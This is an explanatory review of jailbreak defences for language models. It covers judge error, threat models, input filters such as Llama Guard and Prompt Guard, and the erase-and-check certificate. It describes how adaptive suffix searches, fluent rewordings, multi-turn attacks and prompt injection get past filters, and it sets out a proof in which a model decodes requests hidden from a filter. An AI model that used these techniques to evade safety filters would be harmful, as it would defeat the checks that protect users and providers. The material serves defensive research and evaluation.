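# Input filters and random perturbation as defences against jailbreaks, and whether a threat model should include them

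## Jailbreaks, defences and threat models

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a safety-trained language model answer a request that it should refuse. Developers train the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini to decline requests for help with fraud, hacking or weapons. This training works fairly well when people ask plainly, but much less well when they set out to defeat it. Since 2023, researchers have published many jailbreaks and a number of defences. Two kinds of defence act on the prompt. An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model and can block it. A random perturbation defence makes several copies of the prompt, alters each at random, runs the model on all of them and combines the results. Whether either defence works depends on what counts as a success and what the attacker is assumed to know and be able to do.

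### What counts as a success

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns another. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, define a jailbreaking attack as a procedure that starts from a harmful request x, which the model M should refuse, and transforms it step by step into a new prompt x′. The new prompt must keep the intent of x, and the model must answer it. To make that last condition checkable they use a judge J, a model or rule that returns 1 for a successful jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The attacker is then looking for an x′ such that

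J(M(x′), x) = 1.

The judge compares the model's answer with the original request, so a prompt that leads the model to discuss something else should score 0. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, measured in practice as the share for which the judge returns 1.

Nobody has a perfect judge. Boreiko and colleagues remark that having one would be equivalent to solving the jailbreak problem, since a provider could run it on every answer and withhold the bad ones. Real judges make two kinds of error, and both feed into the published number. Suppose that a share s of attacks really succeed, that the judge recognises a fraction R of those successes (its recall), and that it wrongly flags a fraction F of the failures. The rate one should expect to read is

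reported rate = R·s + F·(1 − s).

When s is close to zero, which is what a good defence aims for, nearly all of the reported rate may be F.

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, ran six widely used judges on the same human-labelled answers. The best judge had a false-positive rate of 5.8% on one of the two datasets, so on a similar mix of answers a defence that stopped every attack would still show a success rate of about 6%. On the other dataset, which excluded refusals, people rejected about a third of the answers that one popular judge marked as successes. Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of success. One judge checks whether the answer is an instance of the harmful behaviour, another scores how specific and convincing it is, and a third breaks the request into sub-questions and checks each.

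The choice of judge can greatly change the reported rate of harmful answers. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, had four judges score the same 596 answers and compared their scores with the majority vote of three human annotators, who considered about 45% of the answers harmful. Gao's precision and recall figures imply that a classifier trained for the task labelled about 53% harmful, while three small chat models prompted to act as judges labelled roughly 36%, 8% and 3% harmful. Gao did not tune the chat models' prompts, so the lowest figures probably underrate judges of that type.

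Attacks can also exploit the judge unintentionally. An attack that samples thousands of answers and keeps whichever one the judge flags will tend to collect the judge's mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) found that, in one case, such an attack had the highest raw success rate of those compared, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision (the share of flagged answers that people also called harmful). They put the accuracy of current judges on attacked outputs close to chance. However, their annotators labelled only answers that one judge had already flagged, so the sample leaves out easy refusals and contains many of the cases that fool judges. The raw rates are still unreliable despite this limitation, and *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which tested smaller models, likewise concludes that a reported rate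 can depend more on the judge than on the attack. Success rates are approximate, and comparing two of them makes little sense unless the same judge produced both.

### Suffixes and rewordings

One of the two broad forms of jailbreak is the adversarial suffix, a string, often gibberish, added to the end of a harmful request so that the model complies. The best-known method for finding one is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published by Zou and colleagues in 2023, which changes the suffix token by token to make the model more likely to begin its reply by complying. The settings given for GCG in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) imply about a quarter of a million queries to find a 20-token suffix. But according to *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), a single suffix can work for several requests and several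 models, and GCG reached success rates of up to 84% even on models whose weights the attackers could not see, including GPT-3.5.

A fluent rewording reads like ordinary language. A person or a second language model puts the request in a fictional or professional context, then revises it based on the replies. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) is the standard automated version.

The distinction matters because a defence can work well against one form of attack but do little against the other. Boreiko and colleagues tested several models behind a filter that blocks high-perplexity text, meaning text to which a language model assigns very low probability. For attacks that were not adapted to it, the filter cut the success rate of GCG by 97% on average and that of PAIR by 1%. However, PAIR's success rate had less room to fall. On Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta, PAIR succeeded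 on 4% of requests before filtering, compared with 36% for GCG. The two forms also overlap, since some search methods produce added text that looks natural enough to pass this type of filter.

### Where defences act

A provider can try to stop a jailbreak at several stages. Before the model receives any prompt, safety training adjusts its weights so that it tends to refuse harmful requests. Boreiko and colleagues describe the result as average-case safety, which does not extend to users who actively try to get round it.

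Providers begin a conversation with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's text. Instructions to be safe considerably weaken simple attacks, but determined attackers get past them. Nasr and colleagues tested a defence that uses optimisation to find a protective prompt, and their attacks succeeded 98% of the time.

An input filter checks the prompt before it reaches the model. It can be a statistical test for gibberish, which doesn't consider what the text means, or an instruction filter, which judges what the prompt asks for. A random perturbation defence runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt and looks for the answer that persists across them. An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. It is essentially a judge used in deployment and makes the same two kinds of error: it can miss a harmful answer, or it can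 block a harmless one that an ordinary user wanted. Boreiko and colleagues note that filters built on language models are also neural networks, so an attacker can craft text to fool them.

### What a threat model contains

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions, and the setting in which defender and attacker act. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a methodological guide from the years when this research was mostly about images, treats the threat model as an integral part of any defence because a claim of security has to be falsifiable. An experiment can contradict the claim that a model is robust to attackers who know A and may do B. Without such limits, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, since an unrestricted attacker could tamper with the model's weights.

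Boreiko and colleagues propose a threat model for chatbots in which the attacker's goal is to get an answer that the judge marks as a success. The attacker has the model's weights while preparing the attack, but may send only one text message, which must stay under a perplexity limit and be produced within a fixed computation budget. The threat model also assumes that the provider uses a safe system prompt and that the attacker cannot remove it, start the model's reply, or change the template that separates the user's text from the model's.

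The attacker's knowledge varies most from study to study. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) describes a scale that runs from white-box access, where the attacker has full access to the model and its defences, through grey-box and black-box to no-box, where the attacker has neither knowledge nor direct access. Researchers usually test in the white-box setting because it permits the strongest attacks. A defence that withstands these attacks will also withstand attackers who know less, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

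### The yardstick that images had

An image classifier assigns a picture to a category, and an adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered so that the classifier gets it wrong. Research on these settled quickly on one constraint: the altered picture x′ must stay within a small distance ε of the original x. Under the most familiar version no single pixel may change by more than ε. With a distance measure D, a classifier f and a loss L that grows as the answer gets worse, robustness becomes a definite quantity,

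E [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) ≤ ε ],

which is the worst damage possible within the limit, averaged over pictures x with true labels y. Computing it exactly is usually intractable, so researchers approximate it with the best attacks they have.

The limit on pixel changes keeps the right answer fixed, because a picture of a cat with every pixel slightly shifted is still a picture of a cat. The limit is also the same for every classifier, because it depends only on the original and altered pictures. Researchers could therefore compare attacks and defences from different laboratories directly.

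Boreiko and colleagues credit the common threat model with significant progress but also blame it for stifling work on more realistic ones. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers are not bound by pixel limits, but argue that a classifier that fails even under this restriction will almost certainly fail without it. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) calls progress slow even on this "toy" problem, and considers the corresponding problems for language models less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate.

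Text has no agreed equivalent of the pixel limit. An attacker who alters an image wants people not to notice the change, but Kumar and colleagues point out that this aim makes little sense for a jailbreak. The person who wrote the prompt also wants the answer, so there is nobody to hide it from. A suffix can be gibberish, and longer than the request it follows, and still work. Carlini and colleagues had already noticed something similar in malware detection, where it doesn't matter how much of a program the attacker changes as long as it still does its harm. Jailbreaks are closer to that case than to images. The intent has to stay constant, and checking that requires a judgement about meaning, which brings back the problems with judges.

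Without a common limit, each new attack tends to come with its own. Boreiko and colleagues find that papers report different combinations of query count, running time, length and fluency alongside the success rate, so their attacks can't be compared. They propose a limit on perplexity as a shared measure.

### Adaptive attacks and secrecy

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence or constraint it faces. Carlini and colleagues regard a test without such attacks as close to worthless. Calling a defence effective means claiming that no attack gets through, and existing attacks are weak evidence for that because they were tuned against earlier defences.

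The measured effect of a perplexity filter can depend heavily on whether the attack is adapted to it. An attack called PRS, which searches for suffixes at random, succeeded on 63% of requests to Llama 2 7B without the filter and 0% with it. When Boreiko and colleagues changed the search to keep only suffixes that would pass the filter, the success rate rose to 37%. Without this last test, the filter would have looked like a perfect defence. It still reduced the success rate from 63% to 37%, and in one published example the adaptive suffix took sixty times as much computation to find.

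Nasr and colleagues ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection (instructions planted in material that a model reads on a user's behalf). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, and the team checked the successes by hand to rule out judging errors. They deliberately gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power it would take. A provider may reasonably care about both.

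Security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the system works, so a provider shouldn't rely on keeping its defence secret. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep some information secret if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. An encryption key and fresh randomness meet both conditions, but the design of a filter generally doesn't meet the first. A random perturbation defence may therefore keep its particular random draws secret, provided that the attacker is assumed to know the distribution they come from. Real attackers often know less than this, but assuming that they know everything gives a lower bound on safety that still holds if a secret leaks.

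Carlini and colleagues also require attackers to stay within the threat model that the defence states. An attack on an image classifier that exceeds the limit on pixel changes may be useful research, but it does not break the defence. What counts as a break therefore depends heavily on the threat model, which could treat a filter in three ways. If the filter is a constraint, a prompt that it blocks does not count as an attack, whichever model the attacker is targeting. If the filter is part of the system under test, the success rate describes the model and filter together, and the attacker may target both. If the filter is left out, the success rate describes the model alone, which may be a system that no provider offers.

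## Filters that judge the prompt

An instruction filter gives each prompt x a harm score s(x), usually a number between 0 and 1, and compares it with a threshold τ that the provider has chosen in advance. If s(x) is at least τ, the filter blocks the prompt and the user sees a stock refusal. Otherwise the prompt goes to the model unchanged. A jailbreak x′ of a harmful request x therefore has to get past the filter as well as succeed against the model:

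s(x′) < τ and J(M(x′), x) = 1.

Filters make the same two kinds of error as judges. The recall R is the share of harmful prompts that a filter blocks, and the false-positive rate F is the share of harmless ones that it blocks, so its pass rate on ordinary text is 1 − F. Lowering the blocking threshold raises both R and F, so the provider has to decide how many ordinary users it will turn away to catch one more attack. A threshold that works well on one set of prompts may work badly on another. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes an evaluation of prompt-injection detectors that fixes one threshold at a low false-positive rate and then checks whether it still works on datasets left out of the tuning.

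### Three ways to get a score

The filter that needs the least compute is a small neural network trained on prompts that people have labelled as attacks or harmless. Meta's Prompt Guard, with 86 million parameters, is a common example. It adds almost no delay and needs very little memory, but its training examples alone determine what it flags as an attack, so a provider that wants to change the policy has to train it again.

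A larger language model can classify prompts by following written instructions. An early example is Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) took about 14,000 prompts and answers labelled by Meta's red team (staff who probe systems for weaknesses), fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on three quarters of them and kept the rest for testing. The model's input contains a numbered list of forbidden categories, an instruction to assess either the user's message or the chatbot's, the conversation itself and the required output format. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the numbers of the categories. The probability it gives to "unsafe" as the first word serves as the harm score, so a provider can set a threshold on it.

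During training, Inan and colleagues sometimes deleted the category that a prompt violated from the list in Llama Guard's input and changed the label to "safe". This taught the model to apply whichever list it was given, so a provider can adjust the policy by editing text. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds; 1 is perfect. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, whose categories differ from Meta's, Llama Guard scored 0.837 without adaptation and 0.872 once its input included OpenAI's category descriptions and a few examples. OpenAI's own tool scored 0.856. Llama Guard scored 0.945 on its own test set and 0.626 on ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. This drop is hard to interpret because the sets define harm differently and the measure falls when harmful prompts are rarer. Llama Guard still beat the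 other tools tested on ToxicChat.

A provider can also have the target model assess its own input. SelfDefend runs a second "shadow" instance of a language model, which checks the prompt while the target generates its answer. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply and examines the target's gradients, which indicate how its parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. GradientCuff measures how much small changes to the prompt affect the target's tendency to refuse. A target that checks its own input can at least read every language and code it can answer in, but a jailbreak that works on it as a chatbot may well work on it as a filter too.

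### Most blocked prompts can be harmless

Suppose that 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Out of a million prompts, 100 are harmful and the filter blocks 95 of them. It also blocks 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 harmless prompts. The share of blocked prompts that are really harmful is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.94%.

So more than 99 out of 100 blocked prompts were harmless. If a share π of prompts is harmful, a filter with recall R and false-positive rate F has precision πR / (πR + (1 − π)F). When π is tiny, F affects precision far more than R does. Raising the recall from 95% to 100% would lift the precision only to about 0.99%. For half the blocked prompts to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

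*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports false-positive rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for Prompt Guard and 2.2% for OpenAI's moderation tool on one set of harmless prompts. If recall stayed at 95%, their precision would be about 8.7%, 1.6% and 0.4% respectively. But a very low false-positive rate often goes with low recall. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested three earlier Llama Guard models, which allowed 97% to 99% of harmless prompts but caught only 4.5% to 21.8% of harmful ones.

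A filter with low precision can still be useful. In the example, 99% of ordinary users notice nothing, and the others lose a few seconds and feel some irritation. But a block is very weak evidence against the person who wrote the prompt, and a provider that suspended accounts after a single block would mostly suspend the wrong people. It could instead pass the blocked prompts to a slower, more careful check, which would have to process only about 10,000 of the million.

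### Thirteen set-ups compared

Developers have usually tested their filters on attacks and models of their own choosing. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, put 13 set-ups through the same tests. They use "guardrail" for any external mechanism that monitors a model's inputs, outputs or internal states, and classify guardrails by six properties:

- when they act: before, during or after the model's work;
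- what they run on: fixed rules, a small trained model or a large language model;
- how much they look at: single tokens, a whole prompt or a whole conversation;
- whether they leave the prompt as it is or alter it;
- whether they need access to the inside of the target model;
- whether they explain their decisions.

Wang and colleagues measure security by the attack success rate of the whole system and by the share of attack prompts that the guardrail lets through. They measure efficiency by the added delay and memory, and utility by the false-positive rate on two sets of harmless prompts, one of which contains prompts that look toxic.

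The table gives their averages over nine attacks on Llama 3 8B for the set-ups that assess the prompt. GPT-4o was the judge.

| Filter | How it gets its score | Attack prompts let through | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 23.7% |
| Llama Guard | language model | 70.4% | 22.7% |
| GradSafe | target's gradients | 64.0% | 22.4% |
| Prompt Guard | small classifier | 59.7% | 16.3% |
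| SelfDefend (asks about intent) | shadow model | 36.1% | 15.0% |
| WildGuard | language model | 35.2% | 14.3% |
| GuardReasoner | language model that reasons first | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| GradientCuff | target's refusal behaviour | 26.9% | 14.8% |

Even the best of these filters let more than a quarter of the attack prompts through. The attacks succeed much less often than that because Llama 3 refuses most of them even without a filter, which also limits how much any filter can lower the success rate. For example, Llama Guard passed 95% of a set of harmful prompts in Bengali, but Llama 3 gave harmful answers to only 4.4% of the set, with or without the filter.

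The averages also hide large differences between attacks. Prompt Guard blocked all 1,000 jailbreaks that people had written and shared online. It also blocked every prompt from LLM-Fuzzer, an attack that mutates such templates and succeeded on 49% of requests without a filter. But it let through 94% of the prompts from TAP, a successor to PAIR that produces fluent rewordings. X-Teaming, which spreads a request over several turns of conversation, succeeded on 91% of requests without a guardrail and on more than 90% with most guardrails. GradientCuff reduced its success rate to 64%. Guardrails that read the whole conversation did no better than the others, so the problem isn't simply that a filter sees one message at a time.

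Stronger protection came with losses in efficiency or usability. GuardReasoner, which reasons explicitly, step by step, before deciding, had the lowest average attack success rate but the longest delays and the highest memory use. SelfDefend, when set to assess the prompt directly, blocked 22% of the harmless prompts that look toxic. Wang and colleagues combine five equally weighted measures into one score, which ranks Prompt Guard first and GuardReasoner, as an input filter, last. A provider worried about rare but serious misuse would be unlikely to accept equal weights. The trade-off itself seems robust, though. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which tested six guardrails on language models that control physical agents, also found trade-offs between protection, usability and efficiency.

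### Prompts unlike the training data

A filter learns from attacks already collected, so its score on a standard test may be a poor guide to how well it catches new ones, particularly if the test prompts come from the same collections as the training prompts.

Young compared ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate model overall, scored 91.0% on the public prompts but only 33.8% on the new ones. All ten models did worse on the new prompts, although the gap for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B was only 6.5 percentage points. Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training, which is plausible but unproven. Alternatively, the new prompts may be harder to recognise than the public jailbreaks, because most of them present a request as business or academic work. The size of the drop is uncertain because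 there were only 145 new prompts, all from a single author, but sampling error of about eight points either way can't account for a gap of 57.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliarity. Its filters are linear classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, and they were trained on prompts pooled from 18 datasets. The study compared ordinary cross-validation, where the test prompts are new but come from the same datasets as the training prompts, with a stricter test that leaves out one whole dataset at a time. The measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Across four language models, ordinary cross-validation overstated AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 points relative to the stricter test.

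The cause appears to be shortcuts. Datasets differ in length, formatting and common phrases, and a second classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. If one source contains only attacks and another only harmless chat, a filter can do well by recognising the source. Between 28% and 44% of the classifiers' most important features depended on the dataset in this way. Such a filter may miss a new attack that lacks the familiar features and flag a harmless prompt that happens to have them.

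Detection also depends on how closely a prompt resembles the filter's training examples. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) removed one type of jailbreak at a time from the training data of a small classifier. Detection stayed near perfect for three types that closely resembled some of the remaining examples. It dropped most for appeals to ethics, the type least similar to the rest.

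Some newer filters seem to hold up better. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) presents FrameShield, which reads the target model's activations, and finds a relatively small performance gap in most cases between harmful goals used in calibration and new ones. However, this tests new goals in familiar disguises, which is easier than testing new disguises. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports that its filter, ARBITER, was trained on one dataset and detected reliably on another made up of jailbreaks. This is a fairer test of new disguises, but it covers only one pair of datasets. Neither result involves attackers trying to get past the filter.

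### Deceiving the filter

An attacker who knows about a filter can deliberately look for prompts that it misjudges. The filter is a neural network, and small changes in wording shift its score. Since it learned which features tend to accompany harmful requests, not harm itself, some wording will usually keep the harmful intent without those features. The attacker can search for that wording with the same methods used to find jailbreaks of the model. Meta has published Llama Guard's weights, so anyone can run this search against it without sending the provider any suspicious prompts.

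Filters built on language models have a further weakness, because they take instructions in the same form as the text they assess. Inan and colleagues warn that prompt injection might alter or bypass Llama Guard's intended use. Young found that two guard models sometimes stopped classifying and produced the harmful content themselves, a related failure that needed no special knowledge of the filter. One was Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the model with the smallest gap between public and new prompts.

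On the other hand, an attacker has to get one text past two models, and a change that lowers the harm score may make the prompt less effective against the target. Wang and colleagues tested nine attacks, three of which (TAP, LLM-Fuzzer and X-Teaming) adjust their prompts to the guarded system's responses. With WildGuard in place, LLM-Fuzzer's success rate fell from 49% to zero within its limit of 200 queries and TAP's fell from 13% to 3%, while X-Teaming's rose from 91% to 96%. That rise is probably chance, since the attack writes new prompts on each run and there were only 100 requests. The other six attacks were not adapted to the filter. GuardReasoner stopped every GCG attack, for example, but the suffixes had been optimised against Llama 3 alone. These figures are best read as the protection a filter gives against attackers who haven't studied it, and the adaptive attacks by Nasr and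 colleagues give reason to expect less protection against attackers who have.

### A proof that some models cannot be filtered

Better training data might fix some of these failures. But under certain assumptions, a good enough filter doesn't always exist, as *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves using cryptography.

The setting is a powerful, untrusted model guarded by a filter. The filter's designers may query the model as often as they like during training, but the filter can't use the model's weights and must run significantly faster than the model. It must also let innocent prompts through with high probability. These prompts come from a generator G, which is itself a weak language model and must be able to produce a great many different prompts. The setting also assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. Their maker can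 produce them quickly, but anyone else needs a set amount of computation to solve them, even with many processors in parallel.

The theorem states that for every such G there are a model M′ and a second generator G′, about as fast as G, with two properties. Prompts from G′ can make M′ produce harmful outputs, and no filter significantly faster than M′ can tell them apart from G's innocent prompts.

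The puzzle in the proof is to compute

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n,

where n is the product of two large primes p and q. Whoever made the puzzle knows p and q and can replace the exponent 2^t by its remainder modulo (p − 1)(q − 1), which makes the calculation short. As far as anyone knows, everybody else has to square t times in a row. The proof sets t so that M′ has time for this and the filter doesn't. G′ derives a key from the solution and encrypts a harmful request with it, so that puzzle and ciphertext together look like random bits.

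G′ then turns those bits into an ordinary-looking prompt. A language model writes by choosing at random among likely next tokens, and G′ runs G with the disguised bits in place of the random choices. The innocent prompts have to be varied because G must make enough random choices to hold the message. M′ contains a copy of G, which it uses to recover the bits from the prompt. It then solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that runs too quickly to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish the prompt from any other sample from G.

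Ball and colleagues also prove that even filters much slower than the model fail if the attacker and the model share a secret key, or if the model holds the private key that matches a public key. Another theorem gives a similar result for output filters. A final theorem covers filters that edit prompts instead of blocking them, but it relies on watermarks that survive those edits, and they acknowledge that fully provable watermarking doesn't exist yet.

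The theorem proves that some model defeats every fast filter, not that every model does. The model it uses, M′, is unusual because its makers have built it to look for hidden messages and obey them. Ball and colleagues concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but reply that flaws which looked artificial have led to real losses before, citing the 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts, which cost more than 60 million dollars. This is a fair reason for caution, particularly with a model whose developer one doesn't trust, but it isn't evidence that current chatbots decode hidden messages. Their conclusion that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety holds if safety means a guarantee for every model. It doesn't follow that a particular filter in front of a particular chatbot will fail, and the theorem gives no estimate of how many real attacks such a filter stops or how much effort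 it takes to get round it. The theorem is also compatible with the certificate of erase-and-check, a filter that guards against text added to a recognisable harmful request, because in the theorem's attack the filter never receives such a request.

The proof also does not cover filters that read the model's internals, as FrameShield and GradientCuff do, and its main theorem does not cover filters about as slow as the model. Ball and colleagues still object to slow filters, because a filter as powerful as the model would itself need aligning, and one might then use it in place of the model.

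The gap in ability that the proof exploits also occurs in practice, in a milder form. Attackers already disguise requests with ciphers, other encodings and languages that safety training covers poorly, and a strong model may understand these when a small filter can't. Llama Guard's fine-tuning data was entirely in English, which probably explains why it let nearly all of the Bengali prompts through. Llama 3 refused or failed to answer most of those prompts, but a provider can't count on the model to refuse the prompts that its filter misses.

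## The erase-and-check filter and its guarantee

Kumar and colleagues tested how far an added string can mislead a filter by using GCG to optimise suffixes against their own small classifier. The classifier caught every harmful request in the test without a suffix and none with 12 added tokens. Their defence, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from the prompt, runs an existing filter on every shortened version and on the full prompt, and blocks the prompt if the filter classifies any of them as harmful. It comes with a certificate, which is a proof that the defence holds against every attack of a stated kind and size, in this case added text up to a chosen length.

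### The proof for suffixes

Let h be the filter, with h(Q) = 1 if it judges a prompt Q harmful and 0 otherwise. The provider chooses a maximum erase length d. Write E_i(Q) for the prompt Q without its last i tokens. Erase-and-check then returns

EC(Q) = max { h(Q), h(E_1(Q)), …, h(E_d(Q)) },

so a single harmful verdict is enough to block the prompt.

Suppose the attacker starts from a request P that the filter classifies as harmful, so h(P) = 1, and adds a suffix α of l tokens, where l is at most d. The provider receives Q = P + α. Deleting the last l tokens of Q gives back P, so E_l(Q) = P. Since h(P) = 1, EC(Q) = 1. The provider doesn't need to know l, because the procedure tries every length up to d.

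The proof uses only the length of the suffix α, so the guarantee holds whether the suffix is gibberish or fluent, and even if the attacker has the filter's weights and unlimited computing power. It also covers adaptive attacks that nobody has invented yet, which is true of few other jailbreak defences. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens. Erase-and-check covers all of them with 21 checks, one for the full prompt and one for each of the 20 shortened versions.

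The filter may also be partly random, as a language model that samples its answers is. The same argument then shows that erase-and-check is at least as likely to catch P + α as the filter is to catch P. Averaged over a set of harmful requests, this becomes

E[EC(P + α)] ≥ E[h(P)] for every α of at most d tokens.

The right-hand side is the filter's recall on plain requests, which anyone can measure without running an attack. It is a lower bound on the recall of erase-and-check when attackers add suffixes.

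One harmful verdict is enough to flag a prompt because an attacker who wants an answer has no reason to make a harmless prompt look harmful. Older certificates, developed for image classifiers, have to protect every label, so they usually rely on a majority vote over noisy copies of the input. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over the same shortened versions of the prompt could certify suffixes of at most d/2 tokens, which is 10 when d is 20. The bound is lower if the filter flags as harmful only a few of the shortened versions of the plain request.

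### Blocks and scattered tokens

The suffix procedure guarantees nothing if the attacker puts the string at the front of the request, since deleting from the end never removes it. Kumar and colleagues therefore cover two more general cases. In insertion, the attacker adds one unbroken block anywhere in the prompt, and the procedure deletes each possible block of up to d tokens in turn. In infusion, the attacker scatters up to d tokens anywhere, and the procedure deletes each possible set of up to d tokens in turn. The proof is almost the same, because one of the deletions must remove exactly what the attacker added and leave the original request. The guarantee holds even if an insertion splits one of the request's own tokens, because the procedure turns the remaining tokens back into text before passing them to the filter.

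The number of checks changes a great deal. For scattered tokens in a prompt of n tokens it is the number of ways to choose at most d of them:

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d).

With n = 30 and d = 3, this is 1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526. The table compares the three cases for a received prompt of 30 tokens, including any the attacker added.

| Added tokens | Growth in checks | Checks for up to 3 tokens | Checks for up to 20 tokens |
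|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | d | 4 | 21 |
| One block anywhere | n·d | 88 | 411 |
| Scattered anywhere | n^d | 4,526 | about 1.05 billion |

The number of checks erase-and-check needs depends on where the adversarial tokens can appear. For a 500-token prompt, a guarantee against a 20-token suffix takes 21 checks, while a guarantee against 3 tokens scattered through the prompt takes about 21 million. The procedure can also handle several separate blocks of adversarial tokens, but the number of checks grows as (nd)^k for k blocks, where n is the length of the prompt and d is the maximum length of a block, both in tokens.

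Existing attacks such as GCG fall under the suffix and insertion cases, and Kumar and colleagues knew of none that needed scattered tokens. A provider could reasonably decide that the third guarantee isn't worth the extra computation, though an attacker who knew this would have a reason to develop a scattered-token attack.

### The 92% and 100% results

Kumar and colleagues tested two filters. The first was Llama 2, which they instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". They counted any answer without the words "not harmful" as harmful. The second was DistilBERT, a much smaller language model, which they fine-tuned as a classifier. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a collection of 520 blunt requests published with GCG. They generated 520 safe prompts with ChatGPT.

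Llama 2 caught 92% of the harmful requests, averaged over repeated runs, and DistilBERT caught 100% of those it was tested on. By the theorem, these are also the certified rates for all three kinds of addition and any d. With suffix deletion and an erase length of 20, the procedure passed 97% of the safe prompts when it used Llama 2 and 98% when it used DistilBERT.

The 100% comes from a test on 120 AdvBench requests that the DistilBERT classifier had not seen. Kumar and colleagues had trained and validated it on the other 400, which were written in the same style. All its harmful examples came from AdvBench, and all its safe ones were prompts written by ChatGPT, asking for such things as the principles of supply and demand or the traditions of Halloween. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising the source of a prompt, as *When Benchmarks Lie* found with other filters. Even if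 future requests resembled AdvBench exactly, 120 successes out of 120 would be compatible with a miss rate of about 2.5%.

Llama 2's 92% is more informative in this respect, because Kumar and colleagues did not train the model on either collection. But this figure, too, was measured only on blunt requests. The certificate extends a filter's recall on plain requests to requests with added text, so any overestimate of that recall carries over too.

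The prompts were also all short, at between 8 and 33 tokens. Safe prompts averaged about 14, so an erase length of 20 would delete a typical one entirely. This probably explains why the DistilBERT version took almost the same time in insertion mode with a maximum of 10 tokens (0.28 seconds) as with 30 (0.30 seconds). With scattered tokens, checking even these short prompts became slow. The average time on one A100 graphics processor was 0.32 seconds for up to 2 tokens, 4.59 for up to 4 and 28.11 for up to 6.

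The suffix version needs less computation by comparison, but the amount depends on the filter, which has to reread nearly the whole prompt at each check. *SecurityLingua* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, reports that erase-and-check uses about 9,000 extra tokens per query. The delay was 4.2 seconds when the checks ran one after another and 0.88 seconds when they ran in batches. A small classifier would need far less computation. In Kumar and colleagues' suffix tests, DistilBERT was up to 20 times as fast as Llama 2.

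### False alarms accumulate

Every extra check gives the filter another chance to block a harmless prompt. If it wrongly flags a harmless text with probability f, and its errors on different versions are independent, the chance that m checks produce at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^m.

With f = 0.5% and the 21 checks of the suffix case, this comes to about 10%, so erase-and-check would wrongly block 1 user in 10, compared with 1 in 200 for the filter alone. With 4,526 checks, it would block almost everyone. To keep the total at 10% with that many checks, the error rate per check would have to fall to about 1 in 43,000.

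Real checks are correlated, so the formula overstates the problem. Two neighbouring versions of a prompt differ by a single token, and a filter that passes one will usually pass the other. If the verdicts always agreed, the false-alarm rate would stay at 0.5% however many checks there were. Kumar and colleagues' results for DistilBERT are much closer to this case than to independent errors. When the procedure deleted up to 6 scattered tokens, it still passed 119 of 120 safe prompts (99.2%). A prompt of average length has about 6,500 shortened versions in that setting, so if errors were independent, a rate of even 0.1% per check would have blocked nearly every prompt. Llama 2 did worse, with accuracy on safe prompts falling faster in insertion mode than in suffix mode, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to 12 deleted tokens.

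Erasing part of a harmless prompt can make it look harmful. The first five words of "How do I kill a Python process?", for example, are not obviously from a programming question. Kumar and colleagues prepared both filters for such fragments. They told Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request was unclear or incomplete, and they included shortened versions of the safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data. A provider that used an ordinary filter in the procedure without such preparation should expect more false alarms than Kumar and colleagues found.

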